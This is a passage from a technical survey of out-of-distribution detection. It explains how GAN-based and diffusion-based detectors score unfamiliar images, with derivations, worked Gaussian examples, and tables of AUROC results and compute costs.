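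A GAN can fail to generate some kinds of images in its training data, which is known as mode dropping. Suppose one chest X-ray in fifty shows a pacemaker. A generator that never draws pacemakers can still fool the discriminator, because each image it produces looks real. Maximum-likelihood training would heavily penalise a model for giving the pacemaker X-rays almost no probability, but the GAN objective has no such term. When a patient with a pacemaker arrives, the generator can't produce a matching image, so the detector raises a false alarm. f-AnoGAN adds an encoder after GAN training, but this can't correct the problem because the generator stays fixed. GANomaly is less prone to it because its pixel term trains the generator to reconstruct every training image.

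Training is also unstable, because each network's objective changes as the other improves. *MedIAnomaly* describes GAN-based detectors as "intractable to train" and prone to memorisation. One version of Zenati and colleagues' detector had an average precision of 0.870 over ten runs on the intrusion data, with a standard deviation of 0.113. GANomaly and f-AnoGAN adopted training methods intended to reduce the instability.

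The discriminator looks like a ready-made detector, since it has learned to recognise real images. But it learns to tell them from the generator's images, not from everything else. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+p_G(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of the real data and $p_G$ that of the generated images. This depends only on the ratio of the two densities. If the generator is perfect, the ratio is 1 and the output is one half for every familiar image. For foreign images both densities are close to zero, so training provides almost no examples there and the output can be anything.

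Schlegl and colleagues found that AnoGAN's discriminator alone had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.89 for the full method, and missed almost half of the diseased patches at its best threshold. The discriminator's intermediate features were more useful than its final output, so later detectors kept them in the OOD score.

### Where GAN detectors remain in use

The search-based AnoGAN is now mainly of historical interest, but detectors that combine an encoder with adversarial training are still used. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes one that inspects strips of five plastic vials on a pharmaceutical manufacturer's factory line. The model builds on *GRD-Net* (2026), which reuses GANomaly's encoder-decoder-encoder structure and its three losses.

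Training used 2.8 million patches from good strips. Random smooth noise covered parts of many patches, and the network had to restore those parts, which discouraged it from copying the input. The OOD score is one minus the structural similarity between a patch and its reconstruction. Structural similarity compares local patterns instead of single pixels.

Each strip produces 60 patches, and the line leaves 500 milliseconds between strips. At AnoGAN's speed of about 7 seconds per image, checking one strip would take seven minutes. The system rejects a strip if any patch fails, so the threshold must keep the false-alarm rate per patch low. If each good patch had an independent 1% chance of failing, the system would reject 45% of good strips. Ferrari and colleagues used defective samples to help set the threshold, which is possible in a factory that knows its usual defects but not in a system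 that must handle unknown inputs.

*SAGEGAN* (Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing, 2026) detects malware by converting program files into images and training only on harmless software. Its generator follows StyleGAN, which controls an image separately at coarse and fine scales, and the encoder supplies a code for each of seven layers. The OOD score combines reconstruction error with the discriminator's response. The AUROC was 0.898 on a test with malware from 214 families. The generator omits the random noise that StyleGAN normally adds at each layer because the noise made the OOD scores less stable, although it sharpened the images.

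The ATLAS particle-physics experiment trained a combined VAE and GAN for its trigger but runs only the encoder, according to Giacalone (2026) in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. *Prediction of cardiovascular events after carotid endarterectomy* applies f-AnoGAN with a newer generator, StyleGAN2, to tissue images, and *AutoQC-Bench* uses f-AnoGAN as a baseline for microscopy. Many researchers have moved to diffusion models for new reconstruction methods, and Lu and colleagues link this change to more stable training and better images.

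## Reconstruction with diffusion models

An autoencoder's bottleneck is part of the network, so changing its size means training a new model. With a diffusion model, researchers can instead vary the noise added to an input before the model restores it, which controls how much of the input survives. They began building reconstruction detectors on this idea in late 2022. The early detectors beat autoencoders on many of the standard pairs of image datasets but needed hundreds or thousands of network passes per image. They also kept the assumption that out-of-distribution inputs reconstruct badly. Later analysis showed that this assumption can fail even for a perfect model.

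### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on ID data.
2. Mix the input $x$ with noise to make $x_t=\alpha x+\beta\varepsilon$ at a chosen noise level.
3. Remove the noise with the model to get a reconstruction $\hat x$.
4. Use the distance between $x$ and $\hat x$ as the OOD score.

The third step can take one pass or many. A single pass of the denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and this average looks blurred when there is a lot of noise. Removing the noise gradually over many passes returns a single sharp image from among those possible clean images.

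A Gaussian example shows how noise acts as a bottleneck. Suppose familiar images have variance $\sigma^2$ around zero in some direction. After noising and one ideal denoising pass, the share of the input's position along that direction that survives, on average over the noise, is

$$\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2\sigma^2+\beta^2}.$$

| Noise level | Direction with variance 4 | Direction with variance 0.25 |
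|---|---|---|
| Low ($\alpha^2=0.9$, $\beta^2=0.1$) | 97% | 69% |
| Medium ($\alpha^2=\beta^2=0.5$) | 80% | 20% |
| High ($\alpha^2=0.1$, $\beta^2=0.9$) | 31% | 3% |

A linear autoencoder keeps some directions in the data intact and drops the rest, whereas noise weakens every direction and erases those with the least variation first. In photographs, broad shapes vary a lot and fine details vary little, so a low noise level erases only detail and a high one erases shapes too. The diffusion model then uses what it learned about familiar images to fill in what is missing.

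Too little noise leaves both familiar and foreign inputs almost unchanged, while too much produces a new image that barely resembles the input, so even familiar inputs get large errors. The best noise level depends on how the foreign inputs differ from the familiar ones. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) argues for low levels when both kinds of input are satellite images, because they share their overall structure and differ in the details.

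### Combining many noise levels

*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) presents DDPM-OOD, a detector that avoids having to choose a single noise level. It noises copies of the input to 100 evenly spaced levels and denoises each copy step by step. It then compares each reconstruction with the input using the mean squared error between pixels and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which measures the distance between the two images' internal features in a pre-trained image network.

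Errors naturally grow with the noise level, so the detector converts each one to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for held-out familiar images at that level. The OOD score is the average of all 200:

$$\text{OOD score}(x)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{t}\sum_{m}\frac{d_m(x,\hat x_t)-\mu_{m,t}}{s_{m,t}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of noise levels, $d_m$ is one of the two distances, and $\mu_{m,t}$ and $s_{m,t}$ are its mean and standard deviation on the held-out images. More elaborate ways of combining the errors, such as a support vector machine, did worse.

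Graham and colleagues also tested each distance by itself, and tested single noise levels using an adapted version of AnoDDPM, an earlier detector. Noise levels run from 0 to 1,000. The figures are AUROCs, with the familiar dataset listed first.

| Noise levels and distance | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 250, squared error | 0.918 | 0.378 | 0.602 | 0.904 |
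| Level 500, squared error | 0.815 | 0.510 | 0.641 | 0.748 |
| 100 levels, squared error | 0.924 | 0.402 | 0.703 | 0.973 |
| 100 levels, LPIPS | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.505 | 0.923 |
| 100 levels, both | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.990 |

Neither single level works best on every pair. Using all 100 levels helps on most pairs, partly because averaging many reconstructions smooths out random variation. But it does not fix the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, where squared error scores SVHN's house numbers as closer to the training data than CIFAR-10's photographs. Switching to LPIPS fixes that pair but makes detection much worse on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so the choice of distance measure matters at least as much as the number of levels.

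With both distances, DDPM-OOD beat DoSE, the strongest of the likelihood corrections in the comparison, on 13 of 15 pairs. Some of the largest gains came on upside-down images, which have the same colours and textures as the originals. AUROC for distinguishing upright from upside-down faces rose from 0.696 to 0.933, but for CIFAR-10 photographs it still reached only 0.632. On a medical dataset with six kinds of scan, such as hand X-rays and head CTs, every AUROC was at least 0.993, though distinguishing kinds of scan is much easier than finding a rare disease.

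In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for diffusion reconstruction. They tested a model that regenerates each image as a healthy one and compares it with the original using squared error and LPIPS. Across six medical datasets, its average AUROC was 0.758 for classes missing from the training data and 0.774 for images from other datasets, which should have been much easier to detect. They note that such models can reproduce a diseased image faithfully and so miss the disease.

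### Masking and repainting

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) removes information by masking half of the image instead of adding noise, then has a diffusion model repaint the masked half. Its detector, LMD ("Lift, Map, Detect"), divides the image into an 8 by 8 checkerboard and masks alternate squares. The model starts from pure noise and denoises the whole image in small steps. After each step, the detector overwrites the unmasked squares with the original image, noised to the current level, so that the model repaints the masked squares to fit their surroundings.

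LMD repeats the masking and repainting ten times, swapping the masked and unmasked squares each time so that every part of the image gets repainted. The OOD score is the median of the ten LPIPS distances, which reduces the effect of an occasional bad repainting of an in-distribution image or an unusually good one of an OOD image.

Choosing the mask poses the same problem as choosing an autoencoder's code size. In a test of MNIST digits against Japanese characters, a single square mask in the centre gave an AUROC of only 0.479, because it hid too much for the model to restore even the familiar digits. The checkerboard mask gave 0.984. Detection also works without a mask. When Liu and colleagues instead added noise to the halfway level and removed it, also ten times, they got an AUROC of 0.976 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.992 for repainting.

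The distance measure again made the largest difference:

| Distance | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.155 | 0.548 |
| Structural similarity | 0.329 | 0.624 |
| LPIPS | 0.992 | 0.607 |
| SimCLRv2 features | 0.970 | 0.713 |

As with likelihoods computed on learned features, some of the credit belongs to the pre-trained networks behind LPIPS and SimCLRv2.

LMD had an average AUROC of 0.907 over twelve dataset pairs, compared with 0.833 for the likelihood corrected by compressed size. But with SVHN as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, LMD scored 0.914, below the plain likelihood's 0.974.

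Later results for LMD vary. Javid and colleagues measured 0.821 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with the earlier 0.992. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) found LMD weak in its own tests and concluded that it works mainly when the familiar data are highly specialised, such as human faces. Liu and colleagues did get 0.991 for faces against ImageNet photographs, using 100 images from each, but Javid and colleagues measured 0.485 for human faces against animal faces, which is no better than guessing.

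### Subtracting the background

If an out-of-distribution image has a familiar background, a diffusion model may reconstruct most of it unchanged. *Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee et al., 2023) gives the example of a model trained on churches that receives a picture of a bridge. The model turns the bridge into something like a church, but the bridge covers so little of the picture that the overall distance between the original and the reconstruction is small. A church with a complicated background can have a larger distance, because small changes to the background add up.

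Their detector estimates the background's contribution and subtracts it. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and restores it, which gives a familiar-looking image with a similar background. Choi and colleagues call this operation a projection, written $\Pi$. Projecting the result again should change the background about as much as before, but it should change the subject very little because the subject is now familiar. The OOD score is the difference between the two changes:

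$$\text{OOD score}(x)=\mathbb E\,d\bigl(x,\Pi_b(x)\bigr)-\mathbb E\,d\bigl(\Pi_a(x),\Pi_b(\Pi_a(x))\bigr).$$

The distance $d$ is LPIPS, and $a$ and $b$ are two noise levels. Suppose the bridge has a first distance of 0.30 and a second of 0.18, while a church with a busy background has 0.35 and 0.33. The first distance alone ranks the church as more out-of-distribution than the bridge. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives 0.12 for the bridge and 0.02 for the church, which reverses the ranking.

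The subtraction helped most on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, the first distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.667. Subtracting the second raised it to 0.760, and summing the results over several pairs of noise levels raised it to 0.775. LMD reached 0.620 with the same type of model. Choi and colleagues chose the noise levels by testing which ones flagged rotated familiar images, so they needed no foreign data.

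The AUROC was only 0.577 with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution dataset. The method also depends on LPIPS. Replacing it with structural similarity as the distance lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.993 to 0.328.

### Regenerating the image under a label

DiffGuard (Gao et al., 2023) uses the label that the protected classifier predicts for an image. A diffusion model regenerates the image conditioned on that label, and the detector looks for a mismatch with the original. A cat labelled "cat" should look much the same after regeneration. If the classifier labels a bicycle "cat" because it has no better class, the regenerated image will look more like a cat, and the change reveals the mistake.

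This method requires a classifier and a diffusion model that accepts labels, so it doesn't suit unlabelled data. It may also flag an in-distribution image if the classifier predicts the wrong label. That counts as an error on an OOD benchmark, even though the warning could be useful.

A detector can also use class information only when comparing an image with its reconstruction. In one example from *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, the diffusion model reconstructs a cockatiel as a hamster, and the detector identifies the mismatch from the change in class scores.

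### Where the network passes come from

The compute needed for detection depends on the number of steps in each reconstruction multiplied by the number of reconstructions. The table shows both numbers for the three detectors that need no classifier.

| Detector | What runs for each image | Total passes | Passes that must run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 100 reconstructions of 1 to 100 steps | 5,050 | 100 |
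| LMD | 10 repaintings of 1,000 steps | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Projection Regret | 40 projections, each projected again 10 times, and 10 direct projections | about 450 per pair of noise levels | 2 |

DDPM-OOD reconstructs each input from 100 noised copies. The least noisy copy takes one denoising step and the noisiest takes 100, for a total of 5,050 model passes. This total depends on a fast sampler. The original sampler, which takes 1,000 steps from pure noise, would need 50,500 passes. Many of the reconstructions are redundant. Graham and colleagues cut the number from 100 to 25, which reduced the passes to 1,225 and the average AUROC by only 0.006. With 13 reconstructions and 637 passes, the average AUROC fell by 0.015.

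Dropping the highest noise levels also saves passes, but the effect on accuracy depends on the data. Using only the lowest 40% of levels takes 820 passes. This raised AUROC from 0.582 to 0.636 for house numbers against upside-down house numbers, but lowered it from 0.685 to 0.505 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

LMD requires a lot of computation because every repainting starts from pure noise. DiffGuard also runs a chain of denoising steps each time it regenerates an image.

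Projection Regret avoids long chains by using a consistency model, a network trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single pass. It needs about 450 passes in total, assuming that each of the 40 projected images is projected again ten times. Almost all of these passes can run in parallel. Under the same assumption, using 10 first projections and 5 second projections of each reduces the total to about 65 passes, and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell only from 0.775 to 0.761. Replacing the consistency model with an ordinary diffusion model gave an AUROC of 0.763 and took many times the computation.

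Graham and colleagues considered their detector suitable for medical imaging, where an answer within minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues also said that LMD was hard to use in real time. Shorter chains are faster, but the 100-pass medical model that Abdi and colleagues tested still took 0.94 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100.

### Why good reconstruction need not mean familiarity

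In tests by Graham and by Liu, squared error ranked house numbers as more in-distribution than the CIFAR-10 photographs the model had trained on. Javid and colleagues show that this can happen even with an ideal denoiser.

Let $p$ be the distribution of in-distribution images and $q$ that of out-of-distribution images. Given a noisy image $x_t$, the ideal denoiser for $p$ returns $D_p$, the average of the in-distribution images that could have produced it. The analysis also uses $D_q$, the ideal denoiser for $q$, which the detector doesn't have. Noise destroys information, so each denoiser makes some error even on its own data. Let $V_p$ and $V_q$ be the average squared errors of $D_p$ on $p$ and $D_q$ on $q$. They measure how hard each kind of image is to denoise.

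The detector applies $D_p$ to a foreign image. Its error splits into two parts:

$$x-D_p=(x-D_q)+(D_q-D_p).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squared terms and a cross term. For any given $x_t$, the second part is fixed and the first averages to zero, because $D_q$ is by definition the average of the foreign images behind $x_t$. The cross term therefore vanishes, leaving

$$\mathbb E_q\|x-D_p\|^2=V_q+M,\qquad M=\mathbb E_q\|D_q-D_p\|^2.$$

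The average error on familiar images is simply $V_p$. Subtracting it gives the gap between foreign and familiar images:

$$\Delta=(V_q-V_p)+M.$$

The mismatch term $M$ measures how differently the two denoisers treat foreign images. By Tweedie's formula, it can also be written in terms of the two score functions:

$$M=\frac{\beta^4}{\alpha^2}\,\mathbb E_q\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\|^2.$$

The mismatch $M$ is never negative, so it can only help the ranking. But if foreign images are easier to denoise by more than $M$, so that $V_p-V_q>M$, their average error is lower and the ranking inverts.

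Consider a single pixel value with variance 4 in familiar images and variance 1 in foreign ones, both centred on zero, with $\alpha^2=\beta^2=0.5$. The ideal error for a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\sigma^2\beta^2/(\alpha^2\sigma^2+\beta^2)$, which gives $V_p=0.80$ and $V_q=0.50$. The familiar denoiser multiplies the noisy value by 1.13 and the foreign one by 0.71, and the average squared difference between their outputs is $M=0.18$. The foreign value therefore has an average error of 0.68, lower than the familiar value's 0.80. Swapping the two distributions restores the right order:

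| Familiar variance | Foreign variance | $V_q-V_p$ | $M$ | Gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

If each image had 3,072 independent values like these and the detector averaged over enough noise, almost every foreign image in the first case would have a lower error than almost every familiar one. Generating a sharp image in many steps doesn't help in this example, because the model then returns a random plausible value instead of the average, which adds 0.80 to both errors and leaves the gap unchanged.

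The formula closely resembles the identity for likelihoods, except that the term that can offset the mismatch between model and data is a difference in how hard the images are to denoise, rather than a difference in entropy. Both scores therefore favour simple images, and tend to work when one dataset of a pair is treated as in-distribution but fail when the other is. Using only the denoiser's squared error, Javid and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.148 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but 0.993 with the datasets swapped.

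Javid and colleagues also estimated the terms for trained networks, using a second model trained on SVHN in place of $D_q$. With either CIFAR dataset as the familiar data, SVHN images were easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the dataset and the noise level. The sum of the estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed gap, and within 1.3% at low noise levels. Ease of denoising therefore explains the inverted ranking well on these two dataset pairs, which the researchers chose because the inversions were strongest there.

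Foreign inputs can also be easy to reconstruct because they lie between familiar ones. Suppose familiar values are always −1 or 1 and foreign values are always 0. With heavy noise ($\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.98$), the denoiser can't distinguish the two familiar values, so it returns something close to 0. The average squared error is about 0.04 for foreign values and 0.96 for familiar ones. With light noise ($\alpha=0.98$, $\beta=0.2$), it nearly always recovers the right familiar value, and the errors become about 0.84 and almost zero. Ranking inputs by error can therefore give the wrong order at one noise level and the right order at another, which is another reason to use several levels.

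The decomposition applies only to squared error, so it can't be used to predict when LPIPS will fail. Adding LPIPS can correct the ranking of house numbers, but not always. With 64 by 64 ImageNet pictures as the familiar data and house numbers as the foreign data, Javid and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.208 for DDPM-OOD, which uses both squared error and LPIPS. Their own detector keeps the squared error and adds a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input.

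## Scores read from a diffusion model without generating an image

A trained denoiser can supply an OOD score without restoring the image. One pass on a noisy copy estimates the noise and, by Tweedie's formula, the score function. Extra passes on slightly altered copies show how strongly the output responds to the input. A detector can also record features from the denoiser's intermediate layers. Most detectors that use these quantities need between one and about 200 passes.

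### Score norms and the path to noise

The denoiser's output $D(x_t,t)$ gives an estimate of the noise in $x_t$, which equals the score function multiplied by $-\beta_t$:

$$\hat\varepsilon_t=\frac{x_t-\alpha_t D(x_t,t)}{\beta_t}.$$

Ahsan Mahmood, Junier Oliva and Martin Styner proposed a detector in 2021 that uses only the length of this vector. Their method, MSMA (multiscale score matching analysis), measures the length at several noise levels. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, use a version with ten levels, which turns each image into ten numbers:

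$$F(x)=\bigl(\|\hat\varepsilon_1\|,\dots,\|\hat\varepsilon_{10}\|\bigr).$$

A small density model, fitted to these numbers for familiar images, then gives rarer combinations a higher OOD score. Unfamiliar images don't reliably have larger score norms. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that images of house numbers had lower norms than the CIFAR-10 photographs the diffusion model was trained on. The method therefore needs a density model, which can flag values that are too low as well as too high. A density model still can't distinguish images whose values coincide, and the values for CIFAR-100 overlapped heavily with those for CIFAR-10.

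DiffPath, which Alvin Heng, Alexandre Thiery and Harold Soh introduced in 2024, looks at how the estimated noise changes as the image turns into noise. At each level it takes the current estimates of the clean image and the noise and mixes them in the proportions of the next, noisier level:

$$x_{k+1}=\alpha_{k+1}D(x_k,k)+\beta_{k+1}\hat\varepsilon_k.$$

Let $q_k$ be the average squared value of $\hat\varepsilon_k$, and let $\lambda_k=\log(\alpha_k^2/\beta_k^2)$ measure the noise level. The simplest version, as Rouzoumka and colleagues implement it, records how fast $q$ changes over $K$ levels:

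$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(\frac{q_{k+1}-q_k}{\Delta\lambda_k}\right)^2}.$$

A fuller version uses six numbers, three summarising the values of $q$ and three summarising the steps between them. Both versions again need a density model fitted to familiar images. MSMA's ten passes can run in parallel, but DiffPath's must run one after another because each starts from the previous pass's result.

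DiffPath uses the same diffusion model for every choice of familiar data, so a user with new familiar data only has to refit the small density model, which avoids a long training run. DiffPathV2, a 2025 successor by Abdi and colleagues, also uses the geometry of the path. In tests by Javid and colleagues, it raised the average AUROC from 0.784 to 0.810, but the change varied by dataset pair. With SVHN as the familiar data and CelebA as the foreign data, AUROC rose from 0.328 to 0.883. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CelebA still as the foreign data, it fell from 0.887 to 0.513.

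### The ratio of score to curvature

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, compare the squared length of the score function with the curvature of the log density:

$$T(x)=\frac{\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\nabla^2\log p(x)}.$$

The numerator and the denominator have the same average over samples from $p$, by a standard identity for the Fisher information. In high dimensions, both should also be close to their averages for nearly every sample, so $T$ should be close to 1 for familiar inputs.

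For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, the score function is $-x/\sigma^2$ and the curvature is $d/\sigma^2$ everywhere, so

$$T(x)=\frac{\|x\|^2}{d\sigma^2}.$$

With 3,072 dimensions, the ratio $T$ for a random sample averages 1, with a standard deviation of only about 0.025. It is 0 at the centre, which is the densest point, and 4 at twice the usual radius. $T$ therefore detects both the dense but atypical points that the likelihood rule misclassifies and the points that are too far out.

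The Gaussian example is unusually simple. When the spread differs between directions, the ratio gives most weight to the directions with the least spread, which in photographs hold the fine detail. Adding noise makes the spreads more equal, so the noise level determines how much the fine detail affects the ratio.

SCOPED estimates the curvature with Hutchinson's estimator, as diffusion likelihoods do for their spreading term. With a vector $u$ of random signs, $u^\top Au$ equals the trace of the matrix $A$ plus cross terms that average to zero. Take

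$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(1,1)$ gives 7 and $(1,-1)$ gives 3, which average to 5, the trace of $A$. Each estimate requires a Jacobian-vector product, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary pass.

Raw values of $T$ are not comparable between models or datasets, so Barkley and colleagues fit a smooth density to the values for familiar images. They do this at a very low and a moderate noise level, and use the larger of the two OOD scores. This takes two passes and two Jacobian-vector products, which can all run in parallel.

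SCOPED had an average AUROC of 0.892 over nine pairs of image datasets, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath and 0.928 for MSMA, which each need ten passes. A version with a single noise level reached 0.884. Using the best single level for each pair would raise the average to 0.944, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.477 to 0.768. The ratio evidently contains more information than is captured at the fixed noise levels, but finding the best level requires out-of-distribution examples.

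Barkley and colleagues also tested SCOPED on recorded movements of simulated robots. It perfectly separated a humanoid's standing from its walking, even though the physics were identical. On two other robots, the detector did worse when its diffusion model was trained on the most varied recordings than when it was trained on less varied ones.

### The spread of possible clean images

The posterior covariance describes how the possible clean versions of a noisy image spread around the average that the denoiser returns. An identity due to Koichi Miyasawa obtains it from the denoiser's own derivative:

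$$\operatorname{Cov}[x\mid x_t]=\frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

When very different clean images fit the same noisy one, a small change in the noisy image changes how likely each clean image is, and the model's output changes a lot. EigenScore turns this sensitivity into an OOD score by summing the largest eigenvalues of the covariance of the possible clean images. These eigenvalues measure the spread along the directions where the images differ most.

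The full matrix would have more than nine million entries for a 32 by 32 colour image, so EigenScore never builds it. It starts with a few random directions $v$, shifts the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along each, and takes the resulting changes in the output as the new directions. After each round it makes the directions perpendicular again. Over several rounds they turn towards those with the largest spread. If the noisy image is the original plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, each eigenvalue is then about

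$$\lambda\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2c}\,\|D(x_t+cv)-D(x_t-cv)\|,$$

where $c$ is the size of the shift.

With three directions, five noise levels and 20 noise draws per level, one round takes 600 passes. Much of that work seems unnecessary, since cutting the draws from 20 to 5 lowered the average AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.832. The denoising error, which is a single number, averaged an AUROC of only 0.652 in the same tests.

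EigenScore's results are good, but the theory behind it doesn't guarantee them. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that foreign inputs must on average have a larger denoising error, and therefore a larger covariance. However, their proof compares two denoisers on the same data, whereas a detector applies one denoiser to two kinds of data. A later paper that Shoushtari co-wrote decomposes the reconstruction gap and shows that foreign inputs can have the smaller error.

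Javid and colleagues show that the covariance can rank inputs correctly where reconstruction fails, as it did when familiar values were −1 or 1 and foreign values were 0. In their version, the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the foreign data on the plane halfway between them, but only the position across the sheets matters. The ideal denoiser and its posterior variance in that direction are

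$$D(x_t)=\tanh\frac{\alpha x_t}{\beta^2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[x\mid x_t]=1-D(x_t)^2.$$

Averaging over the noise gives these values:

| Noise level | Squared error, familiar | Squared error, foreign | Posterior variance, familiar | Posterior variance, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ($\alpha^2=0.04$) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| Medium ($\alpha^2=0.5$) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
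| Low ($\alpha^2=0.96$) | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

At high and medium noise levels, the error is lower for foreign inputs than for familiar ones. But the variance is highest where the denoiser can't distinguish the sheets, and noisy foreign inputs are in that region more often than noisy familiar ones. Javid and colleagues prove that the average variance is higher for foreign inputs at every noise level in this model. The difference nearly vanishes at high noise, which is one reason to measure it at low or medium levels.

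The covariance works well in this example because the familiar data form separate clusters and the foreign data fall between them. If the familiar data formed a single Gaussian, the ideal denoiser would be linear, with the same derivative everywhere. Every input would then have the same posterior covariance, so the detector could do no better than chance.

### Consistency under flips and rotations

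GEPC, by the group behind the *Sparse Internal Snapshots* paper, checks whether the denoiser treats an image and its transformed copy alike. It flips or rotates the noisy image with a transformation $g$, runs the denoiser on both versions, and undoes the transformation on the second result. With $s(x_t)$ for the estimated score function, the basic discrepancy is

$$r_g(x_t)=\bigl\|s(x_t)-g^{-1}s(g\,x_t)\bigr\|.$$

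The detector normalises this discrepancy, adds similar comparisons of the estimated clean images, and combines the results over several noise levels. Rouzoumka and colleagues used eight passes per image, which can run in parallel because they are independent.

The method assumes that the denoiser is more consistent on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. This assumption is plausible for a mirrored face, which still looks like a face, but less so for an upside-down one, which the training data may never have included. The results depend heavily on the network. On the same dataset pairs, the average AUROC was 0.616 with one type of diffusion network and 0.774 with another.

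### Features inside the network

Most image denoisers are U-Nets. An encoder half turns the image into progressively coarser maps of features, and a decoder half expands them back into an image. All the detectors so far use what comes out at the end. Rouzoumka and colleagues instead record the features on the way, in a detector called CFS (canonical feature snapshots). It works as follows:

1. Add a small amount of noise to the image, equal to about 0.7% of the total variance on a standard noise scale.
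2. Run the denoiser once and record the features from one deep encoder layer and one late decoder layer.
3. For each channel of features, compute the mean and standard deviation over all positions. Call the resulting numbers $z_j$.
4. Compare each number with its mean $\mu_j$ and variance $v_j$ over familiar images, and average:

$$\text{OOD score}(x)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{v_j}.$$

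With two layers, the detector computes one such average for each and takes their mean. The layers are chosen without foreign data, favoring those whose features vary a lot between familiar images but little between noisy copies of the same image.

CFS had an average AUROC of 0.887 with improved-diffusion, an older diffusion network, and 0.916 with EDM, a newer one. The decoder layer alone gave 0.886 and 0.919, so nearly all the information came from that layer. The noise level mattered far more than the choice of layers, and with high noise the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. One hundred familiar images were enough to estimate the means and variances. Replacing the simple average with a nearest-neighbour search raised the two AUROCs to 0.910 and 0.950.

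A test on a transformer-based diffusion model gives more direct evidence that the internal features matter. The reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.778, while features from a late layer, taken from the same pass at the same noise level, had an AUROC of 0.891.

DUO, by Javid and colleagues, uses one internal layer too, but it measures how strongly the features respond to small changes instead of the features themselves. It shifts the noisy image by a small distance $\delta$ along 32 random directions $v_j$ and records the response of the features $\phi$:

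$$r_j=\frac{\phi(x_t+\delta v_j)-\phi(x_t-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}.$$

The sensitivity is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $\frac1M\sum_j r_jr_j^\top$, with $M=32$. This resembles EigenScore, but it uses random directions instead of a repeated search and measures the response before the last layers can hide it. In the trained networks that Javid and colleagues checked with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, sensitivity at the best internal layers was higher for SVHN images than for in-distribution images. At the output, it was about the same or lower.

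DUO averages the sensitivity over three noise levels and combines it with the reconstruction error. After standardising both on familiar images to give $z_J$ and $z_R$, it computes

$$\text{OOD score}(x)=\gamma z_R(x)+(1-\gamma)z_J(x).$$

DUO chooses the layer and the weight $\gamma$ using rotated and flipped familiar images in place of foreign ones. The average AUROC was 0.704 for reconstruction error alone, 0.856 for sensitivity alone, and 0.897 for the two combined. Using one foreign dataset to help choose the layer and noise levels raised the combined score's average to 0.920, so rotated and flipped images are a useful but imperfect substitute.

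### Passes and seconds

Javid and colleagues timed six detectors on one A100 processor, one small image at a time. The AUROCs are averages over their twelve dataset pairs.

| Detector | Passes | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per pass | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 19.1 | 0.771 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 10.3 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 1.4 | 0.838 |
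| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 29.0 | 0.784 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 9.4 | 0.784 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 0.897 |

DUO's settings require 197 passes through the network. Two shifts along each of 32 directions at three noise levels take 192, and the reconstruction error takes one at each of five levels. No pass depends on the result of another, so they can be batched. Each pass consists of hundreds of small operations, and for a single 32 by 32 image the processor spends much of its time starting them. With a batch of 64 shifted copies, the processor starts the same number of operations but does more arithmetic in each. DiffPath's steps must run in sequence, so the processor has to start the operations ten times.

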